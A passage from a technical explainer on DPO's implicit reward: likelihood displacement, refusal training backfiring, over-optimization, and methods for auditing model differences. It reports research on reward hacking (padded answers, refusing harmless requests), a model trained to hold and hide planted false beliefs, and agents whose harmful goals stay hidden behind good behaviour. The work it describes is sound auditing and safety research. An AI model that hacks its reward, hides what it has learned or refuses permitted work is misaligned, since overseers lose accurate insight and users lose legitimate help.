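| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

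When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer, such as a version with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it could go to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, a model that had learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes". Similar results appeared in base models that had not been fine-tuned on chosen answers, so the identity for the reference model's answers cannot be the whole explanation.

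The cause is how training changes the model's hidden representation of the prompt. A token's raw score is the inner product of this representation and the token's output weights. A DPO step moves the representation in the direction of the chosen token's weights minus the rejected token's weights.

Suppose the output weights are (1, 0.2) for "No", (1.2, −0.1) for "Never" and (−1, 0.3) for "Yes", where the first number mostly encodes negation. Subtracting the weights for "Never" from those for "No" cancels the negation they share and leaves (−0.2, 0.3). Moving the representation by this difference changes the raw scores by −0.14 for "No", −0.27 for "Never" and +0.29 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. The same step also adjusts the output weights in favor of "No", so the probability of "No" falls only if the change in the representation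 has the larger effect.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If $H_c$ is the sum of the model's hidden representations at every position in the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. In models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the chosen answers lost more probability when the group's score was higher, and they gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final representations, did not predict displacement.

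### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Displacement caused harm in a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, who tried to train two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, to refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and refusals were labeled as preferred over answers that complied. Because both models already refused most prompts, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, one of them labeled as rejected.

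DPO reduced its loss on these pairs, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts, so the lower loss did not mean that the models were learning to refuse.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of chosen answers also prevented the drop, but it improved refusals less. Most of the pairs in the 5% contained one refusal and one harmful answer. A simpler precaution for this kind of data would be to discard pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers.

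The experiment is an unfavorable case for DPO because the pairs were so similar and the data had a single purpose. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has a good record. Displacement may do more harm in mathematics, because few answers to a problem are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at math and reasoning. The Llama model that Yuan and colleagues trained to score solutions fits this pattern, since it became much worse at solving problems itself.

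*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the part of the update that pushes rejected answers down. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a large step pushes down the last one. The probabilities become about 83%, 14% and 2%. The most likely token gains everything the other two lose, and the second token falls even though it wasn't labelled as rejected. If the second token were the chosen answer to the same prompt, the upward push on it would more than compensate. In longer answers, the two pushes happen in different contexts, so the upward push may not compensate. With a modified optimizer, the probability of chosen answers rose during training and the most likely answers stopped gaining.

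According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a significant part of the fall in a chosen answer's probability during DPO comes from a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. Adding a penalty aimed at such tokens kept the probability of chosen answers roughly level. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the objective, which also changes the formula for the implicit reward.

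### Searching for high-scoring answers

If the implicit reward captured quality well, a search for answers that it favors should keep improving the text. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. For the best policy under a reward, the reward and value terms from the token-level derivation combine into

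$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{K}\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The value at the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, is the same for every answer. Searching for text that is probable under the policy is therefore the same as searching for text that has a high reward and is also probable under the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues applied beam search to Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO at three values of $\beta$, on 256 Reddit posts. With five beams, GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the human-written one 10–15% more often than without the search. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. They interpret this as a sign of over-optimization, in which pursuing an imperfect measure too hard makes the real results worse. How the search handled length may also have contributed, since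 a search for the highest total probability would normally favor short answers.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Researchers first measured over-optimization in two-stage training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on data labeled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against the second model. Past a point, the policy's score from the second model kept rising while its gold score fell.

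DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies deteriorate in a similar way. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. Besides DPO, these were IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC, which stops pushing once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fits the data well:

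$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setup, and the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier used the same formula for two-stage training. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the shared formula is only weak evidence of the same cause.

When a small $\beta$ let the policy move far from the reference model, results were often best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model deteriorated less, especially with IPO. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not stop the decline, so answer length is not the only problem.

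The same experiments compared reward accuracy with win rate across all these policies. The two measures had little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They had a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both. Among IPO policies of the same size, reward accuracy did not help predict which policy wrote better summaries. The experiments used small models on one task, with GPT-4 as the judge, but they are the most direct evidence that reward accuracy is a poor guide to behavior.

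Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers missing from the preference data, the coverage problem described earlier. They reproduced it with a small network that chose among three branches at each step of a tree, trained on a single preference between two paths. All three losses reduced the probability of both paths and shifted a substantial share of probability to paths outside the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adds that these losses constrain a policy only weakly once it is far from the reference model. It proposes reweighting the existing pairs to approximate training on the policy's own answers.

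### Checks before using the score as a forecast

1. Compute ranking accuracy on the same pairs as reward accuracy. The four log-probabilities behind each margin are enough. Pairs with a positive margin and the wrong ranking are those where training moved the policy in the right direction but not far enough.
2. Convert scores into changes in probability. Dividing a score by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives the factor by which the answer became more or less likely. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a score of 0.2 means about 7 times as likely. This applies only to that exact wording. A refusal can have a high score while refusals as a whole become rarer.
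3. Follow the average log-probability of chosen answers during training. If it falls, sample answers to the training prompts and read what has replaced them.
4. Count the behavior itself in samples from the policy and the reference model, with the decoding settings that users will get. Rare behavior needs many samples. It takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens 1% of the time.
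5. Repeat the count at several checkpoints, including some from the first quarter of training, and compare their win rates. A forecast that holds early in training may fail later, when the policy has moved further from the reference model.
6. Test the forecast on new prompts. Pick two kinds of answer, such as agreeing and disagreeing, and use the average difference in their scores to predict which kind became more common relative to the other. Then compare the prediction with the counts from both models. If it is right about half the time, the score may still be useful for ranking answers, but not for predicting what the policy will write.

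## Reading value differences off any two models

The implicit reward poorly predicts how often a policy will do something, but it can still describe how two models differ. The log ratio defines a reward for any two models that give every answer nonzero probability, so neither has to be trained with DPO. Without a DPO run, $\beta$ is arbitrary and can be set to 1.

The models can even come from different companies. The formula gives the reward that would turn Google's Gemma into Meta's Llama, even though Llama was not trained from Gemma. This reward shows only what one model favors relative to the other, so a bias that both models share cancels out. Comparing a DPO policy with its own reference model therefore hides any bias that training left unchanged. Using an outside model as the reference can reveal such a bias, but the reward then also reflects every other difference between the two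 models.

Whether the log ratio measures quality depends on which two models are compared. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the ratio to rank the answers in RewardBench with 221 pairs of Llama and Mistral models, many of them trained without DPO. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two models' Arena-Hard scores and was about 50% when the gap was close to zero.

The best results came from dividing the policy's probabilities by those of a base model or a model with only supervised fine-tuning. For policies trained over several rounds of DPO, this worked better than dividing by the probabilities of the previous round's policy, which was the reference model in training, probably because a ratio to the base model reflects every round of training, not just the last.

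### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used the log ratio to search for the answers that one model favors most relative to another. They adapted exhaustive token search, which *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced for explicit reward models. The method scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An explicit reward model needs a separate pass for each token, but a language model computes all the probabilities in one. For Llama and Gemma, the search covers the 85,517 tokens that their vocabularies share.

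The plain log ratio works badly here. Most tokens are absurd answers with tiny probabilities, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If the first model gives a token probability $p$ and the second gives it $q$, the mixture-weighted score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p).$$

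These invented probabilities show the effect:

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| "Chocolate" | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.0002 |
| Stray symbol | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 13.82 | $7\times10^{-9}$ |

The plain log ratio ranks the stray symbol first, although neither model would ever write it. The weighted score ranks "Freedom" first and "Love" last. Swapping the two models changes only the signs of the scores, which reverses the order. The theory behind the implicit reward doesn't apply to the weighted score, because the second model is the best policy only for the plain log ratio. The weighted score is better understood as a way to list the most visible differences between the models' answers.

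Christian and colleagues compared this formula with seven others by training a known change into a model. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 360 questions and answers, with every answer being one of ten words related to authority, such as "respect", "obedience" and "hierarchy". The new model answered every held-out question with one of these words.

When the test used the same chat template as the fine-tuning, four formulas, including the mixture-weighted score but not the plain log ratio, put all ten words in their top ten. With a different template, the mixture-weighted score tied for first with a version that weights by $q$ alone. It was also specific, since words from the dictionary's other moral categories scored about zero. But this was an easy test, because asking the model a single question would have revealed the change. The result therefore doesn't show that the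 score can find a subtle change.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

When Christian and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of all the shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and the only token below it was the pair of asterisks that starts bold text. They then compared each of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens.

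The 21 comparisons behind this striking pattern are far from independent, because they reuse ten models and a single question. The gap between the two words also tended to grow with model size. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the score of "Freedom" rose from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model to 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability for the word was the same each time, so the larger Gemma must have given it a lower probability. This could reflect a stronger preference for love over freedom, or a tendency of larger models to put more of their probability on their most likely answer.

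Some other high-scoring tokens may result from how the models split words. "Un", "Cur" and "Har" are near the top of Llama's list, presumably because they begin words such as "Unity", "Curiosity" and "Harmony". If Llama splits "Harmony" into pieces and Gemma keeps it whole, "Har" will score high for Llama even if both models are equally likely to produce the word.

Christian and colleagues found better evidence for a general difference by using 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They ranked nouns by each model's own probabilities, without a log ratio. The nouns came from a dictionary that psychologists use to identify two kinds of values. Agency covers individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion covers relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). For the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma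 did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The pretrained versions of both models showed the same split. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one question or on the weighted score.

The same split, which is a difference of degree, appeared in ten leading explicit reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based ones.

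Developers could have caused this difference by using different preference data. To rule that out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Closing most of it took about 100,000 pairs from another dataset. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap. According to Christian and colleagues, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) also found that the base model's influence on values shrank during RLHF but did not disappear.

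These results suggest that a developer choosing between two base models could use the comparison to look for differences in their values before training a reward model on either. So far, the evidence that such differences carry over to reward models covers only a few model families and a few kinds of value words.

### Changes that never reach the answers

In the table of invented probabilities, the second model makes "Chocolate" 100 times as likely, but the word is still rare, so its weighted score is almost zero. Rare tokens can still be useful clues to what a model has learned. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base model over ordinary web text, finds the 100 tokens at each position whose raw scores rose most, and counts which tokens appear in these lists most often. Within one position, the difference in raw scores ranks tokens in the same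 order as the log ratio.

They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs appeared near the top. "Kotlin" matched a belief about that programming language, and "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing it.

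The method gives an auditor leads that still need investigation. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of beliefs, and some matches are loose, such as "Tech" with a belief about discussions of technology. An auditor without the list would have to work out why "chocolate" appeared.

### Recovering a reward from samples

Exhaustive token search and Diff Mining both need the models' probabilities. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a reward from the models' answers alone. The method looks for reward hacking in models trained with RLHF. A policy hacks its reward when it earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model, for example by padding its answers.

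It trains a separate network to tell an aligned model's answers from those of the baseline model it came from. For each prompt, it samples one answer from the aligned model and four from the baseline. The network gives each answer $y_i$ a score $R(x,y_i)$, which implies a probability that this is the aligned model's answer:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x,y_j)}.$$

If the aligned model's answer scores 2 and the four others score 0, the network gives the right answer a probability of 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability.

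By Bayes' rule, the true probability for each answer is proportional to its probability under the aligned model divided by its probability under the baseline. A perfectly trained network would therefore learn the log of that ratio, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. This is the same implicit reward as before, with $\beta$ set to 1. An auditor with both models' weights could compute it exactly without training anything.

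Another advantage of the separate network is that researchers can break its score into parts. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each answer's score then becomes a sum of contributions from individual features. An answer might gain 0.8 for restating the question and 0.5 for adding caveats, but lose 0.2 for being vague.

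The method needs 100 to 500 labeled examples of hacked answers to find the features responsible for hacking. It flags a feature if the feature's average contribution to those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. GPT-4o then describes each flagged feature based on the text that activates it most. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

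To check the recovered rewards against known ones, Beigi and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with five reward models and measured how well each recovered reward's ranking of answers matched the original's. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the paper's abstract gives the highest value. New policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the original aligned models, where 50% would mean a judge could not tell which was better.

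Running DPO on the sampled answers, with the aligned model's answers as the chosen ones, reproduced the aligned model slightly better than using the recovered reward. The win rates were 49.6% and 48.1%, respectively. The case for the separate network therefore depends on the features.

The features did well at detecting hacked answers. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than a randomly chosen normal one:

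| Type of hacking | Original reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimizing an imperfect reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Further training with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The model still refused about 91% of harmful requests, slightly more than before.

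### Planted failures and unknown ones

Beigi and colleagues knew about all three kinds of hacking in advance and gave the method labeled examples of each. The results show that the method can identify the features behind a known kind of hacking and use them to detect more cases. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it can discover an unknown kind. An auditor could look for suspicious features among all those that raise the reward, but the experiments didn't test this.

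Some failures would not show up in the comparison. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in a sample of 50,000. If the baseline model fails as often as the aligned one, the network has no difference to learn. A planted failure can also be too subtle for any comparison of outputs to detect. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two such methods on a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Both missed the assumption and reported only that the model's answers had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes garbled.

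### When several rewards fit

IR³ is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) had already applied this approach to two small Pythia models that RLHF had made less toxic. They trained a reward to score non-toxic text above toxic text, and it classified held-out sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Because they chose toxicity in advance, the experiment did not test whether the method could discover what RLHF had rewarded.

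Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a version of the reward after each of 60 passes of training. Eight of these versions classified text about equally well but differed in how strongly they rewarded harmless text or penalized toxic text. They consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a problem for an auditor, who can't tell from the evidence which version is closest to the reward used in training.

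Assuming a KL penalty, as IR³ does, reduces the ambiguity. With unlimited samples, the log ratio is then fixed except for a number that depends only on the prompt. However, it matches the training reward only if training reached the best policy, and a finite sample is still consistent with several answers.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent this uncertainty by inferring a probability distribution over possible rewards. They add evidence in five rounds, and the distribution narrows with each one. A new 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the average reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing repetitive fragments. The average rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original reward and kept the text fluent.

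A narrow distribution can still be wrong because Bou and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features. More data will narrow the choice of weights even if the true reward has a different form. Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, and treat this as a sign that the method can flag unfamiliar text. But when the reward is a weighted sum, much of that correlation follows from the formula for uncertainty, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

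### Choosing a method

The mixture-weighted score and IR³ suit different kinds of audit:

| | Mixture-weighted score | IR³ |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Next-token probabilities from both models | Sampled answers from both models and labeled examples of hacking |
| Cost | One pass through each model per question | About 50,000 pairs of answers and two networks to train |
| Long answers | No | Yes |
| Main sources of false findings | Word splitting, formatting, chat template, choice of question | Giveaway phrases, wrong descriptions of features |

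The weighted score fails on long answers because their probabilities are so small that every score is practically zero. A simple alternative is to sample full answers from both models and compute the plain log ratio for each. Stray symbols are no longer a problem, because every answer comes from at least one of the models.

An auditor can check with little effort whether a finding from the weighted score is false, by rewording the question, changing the chat template, and seeing whether the same words still rank highest. The auditor can also compare two models from the same family to see how large a difference can be when the family is the same.

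Errors in IR³ are harder to spot. If the aligned model starts every answer with "Certainly", the network can recognize its answers from that word alone. The training loss is then close to zero, but the recovered reward may miss more important differences. Removing common openings and matching the answers for length before training would reduce this risk.

Once an audit has raised a specific suspicion, the log ratio can also help to estimate how often the failure happens. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, do this by running a model's safety fine-tuning in reverse. If $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi_1$ the fine-tuned one, they sample each token $u$ after the text $h$ from

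$$\pi_\alpha(u\mid h) \propto \pi_0(u\mid h)\left(\frac{\pi_0(u\mid h)}{\pi_1(u\mid h)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Values above 0 extrapolate beyond the base model and make the failure that fine-tuning suppressed more common.

One of their models had learned to compare passwords without leaking information through timing. With $\alpha$ at 4.5, it wrote the unsafe comparison in 124 of 1,024 attempts. The method estimates the fine-tuned model's own failure rate from how the probabilities of those 124 answers change with $\alpha$.

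In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. About 1,000 labeled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, which could otherwise require hundreds of thousands of answers. The method requires two models with the same tokenizer, their full next-token probabilities and a reliable automatic test for the failure.

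## Whether the implicit reward is a goal the policy pursues

It is tempting to treat a reward recovered from two models as the trained model's goal. Beigi and colleagues, for example, want to reverse-engineer "the implicit objective an RLHF-trained LLM has actually internalized". That phrase could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose raters preferred answers that admit uncertainty, and DPO trained a policy on their choices:

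| Claim | What it means for this policy | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The score summarizes how much more likely training made answers that admit uncertainty. | Only a mistake in the calculation |
| Predictive | Scores on history questions forecast how training changed the policy's behavior on medical questions. | The policy is no more cautious about medicine than before. |
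| Causal | Something inside the network represents the value of admitting uncertainty and drives what the policy writes. | Removing it leaves the policy just as cautious. |

The descriptive claim is true of any two models, by the definition of the log ratio. The predictive claim is harder to establish, because it requires using a pattern in the scores on some prompts to forecast the policy's answers to others. Computing the log ratio for answers to a medical question doesn't forecast those answers, since the calculation already uses the policy's probabilities for them. Even a good forecast doesn't establish the causal claim, because a collection of separate habits could carry over to new prompts just as a single goal would.

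### Every policy is optimal for its own score

One argument for the causal claim is that the policy is the best possible policy for its implicit reward, so it must be pursuing that reward. The premise is true, but it is no evidence for the conclusion. Take any policy $\pi$, compute its implicit reward, and ask how well another policy $q$ would do on that reward under the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

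The right-hand side is zero when $q$ equals $\pi$ and negative otherwise, so doing well on this objective just means resembling $\pi$. A policy trained on coin flips is optimal for its own score, and so is a network with random weights. Yamashita and colleagues' version of the result explicitly fixes the policy's parameters first and then constructs the reward from them. Rafailov and colleagues note that the reward for which a language model is optimal "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

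This triviality objection doesn't rule out all talk of goals. Any sequence of choices a person makes also fits some utility function, yet learning that a shopper always buys the cheapest brand is informative, because the rule is simple and the shopper's next purchase could contradict it. Calling an implicit reward a goal would need similar support, beyond the fact that the policy is optimal for it.

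Another difficulty is that the score describes only the change from the reference model. In the first toy example, answer A has an implicit reward 1 higher than B's, but the policy produces them almost equally often, at 47% and 43%. If the baseline were instead a policy that picks among the three answers at random, the trained policy would be optimal for the reward $\beta\log\pi$, and A's lead over B would shrink to 0.08. Both rewards describe the trained policy correctly, but the first covers only what preference training added, while the second also includes tendencies from earlier training.

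In the everyday sense, a goal explains what an agent does, regardless of when the agent acquired it. A policy may have a small implicit reward for admitting uncertainty, even though it almost always does so in doubtful cases, if its reference model already did so in 95% of them.

### How much behavior reveals about a reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied the same problem for decades. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Ng and Russell (2000), who formally introduced the field. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed agent acts optimally and that rewards depend only on its state, and they described the many rewards consistent with its behavior. For instance, if a policy always answers A, we learn that A has the highest reward, but not by how much or whether B is better than C.

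The KL penalty removes most of this ambiguity. A policy that is optimal under the penalty mixes its answers, and the proportions reveal the size of each reward gap. What we can infer depends on what we already know:

| What we know or assume | What the policy's probabilities determine |
|---|---|
| The policy always picks the best answer. | Which answer is best |
| It is optimal under a KL penalty, with known β and reference. | Every reward gap between answers to the same prompt |
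| The same, but β is unknown. | The gaps up to a common scale |
| The same, but the reference is unknown. | Nothing about the reward |
| We don't know how its rewards and choices are related. | Nothing about the reward |

The fourth row follows from solving the closed-form solution for the reference model. For any reward $r$, the policy is optimal if the reference model was proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\exp(-r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose we reverse the toy rewards, so that A gets 0, B gets 1 and C gets 2. The same policy is then optimal for a reward that favors C, even though it writes C only 10% of the time, if its reference model gave A 73%, B 25% and C 2%.

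With DPO we know the reference model and β, but these are facts about the training loss. Applying the second row to infer a goal from them assumes that the trained network chooses its answers as if it were weighing that reward against that penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied what happens without such an assumption, when an observer has to learn both the reward and the agent's way of choosing from behavior alone. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this always allows degenerate solutions, even if the observer prefers the simplest combined explanation. For example, an agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes its negative.

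Knowing the reference model and β removes most of the ambiguity Ng and Russell described, that many rewards are consistent with the same optimal policy. It does not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described, that the reward inferred from behavior depends on how rational the agent is assumed to be. If training stopped early or the policy generalized badly, the log ratio may not be a reward that anyone or anything used.

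Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together all the rewards that would produce the same data. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward in the group leads to the same result. Potential-based shaping blurs where in an answer the reward was earned but leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can be ignored when retraining a policy but not when trying to learn what goal the policy pursues.

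Agents add another kind of ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues define a transformation that moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. When a model only writes text, each token has one result, so the transformation changes nothing. But suppose an agent runs a web search that succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for searching and a reward of 2 for a successful search have the same expected value, so both lead to the same policy. We can't tell from the agent's behavior in that setting whether it values finding information or merely searching. Changing the success rate would help distinguish the two. Skalse and colleagues also cite earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behavior from several tasks.

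### Two views of what a goal is

Even if the implicit reward were fully identified, the policy might not pursue it as a goal. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and that the resulting agent doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue it. For example, a model rewarded for polite answers may have acquired polite habits without learning to seek reward.

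DPO looks like an even clearer case. Training never gives the policy a reward, and the log ratio exists only inside the loss. The finished policy also runs without the reference model, so it can't calculate the ratio as an auditor would.

The best reply is that Turner's argument concerns the reward used in training, whereas the implicit reward comes from the trained policy. If training produced polite habits instead of a desire for approval, the log ratio reflects those habits. Turner's argument also removes a reason to expect the learned goal to match the reward, but it doesn't show that they differ. A network might still have learned an internal signal that rises and falls with the score, and we have to look inside the network to find out.

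On the behavioral view, that search is unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They choose a possible goal and build a family of model agents that pursue it with different degrees of skill but otherwise act as randomly as possible. They then find the member that best predicts the real system's actions. The system's score is how much better that member predicts those actions than random guessing does, in log-probability.

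In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model agent also has an 80% success rate and predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, and the difference of 0.19 is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

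The triviality objection applies again when the measure is used on the implicit reward. If the reference model replaces random guessing as the baseline, the model agent that best predicts the policy is the policy itself. The measure then equals the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is how far training moved the policy, regardless of what it moved towards.

MacDermott and colleagues anticipate this, saying that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text "would not be very insightful". They suggest defining the goal over something other than the system's own actions, such as the state of the world afterwards, or penalizing complicated goals. The implicit reward has neither safeguard, since it is a score for the policy's own text and specifying it takes two complete language models. The behavioral view therefore doesn't support calling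 the raw log ratio a goal. It could support calling a short rule a goal, such as "prefer answers that admit uncertainty", if the rule reproduces most of the log ratio and also predicts what happens next.

Such a rule may be narrower than what the raters wanted. MacDermott and colleagues ran agents in a small grid with a cliff and a row of goal squares. When several squares carried the same reward, the optimal agents headed for the nearest ones. As the row grew longer, the full reward predicted their moves less well, but a narrower goal covering only the nearest squares still predicted them well.

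Critics of the behavioral view point out that different internal states can produce the same actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for examining an agent's internal states. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so failure doesn't prove that it has no goal. And an agent with a harmful goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal.

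One study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on text versions of grid mazes. Reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it responded to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But a key distracted the agent even when there was no door to open. It picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Someone who saw only these moves might conclude that the agent had a goal of collecting keys.

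Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze and the agent's planned moves, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with both. Some moves that look aimless in the real maze may therefore make sense given the agent's imperfect map. This is useful evidence about the agent's beliefs and plans, but decoding information from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

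A defender of the behavioral view can answer that a hidden goal must affect behavior in some situation, so testers should try more situations. That is right in principle, but testers may be unable to create the situation that would reveal the goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that studying a network's mechanisms could have advantages when conditions change, because their own measure depends on the situations in which they observe the system.

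### What DPO changes inside a model

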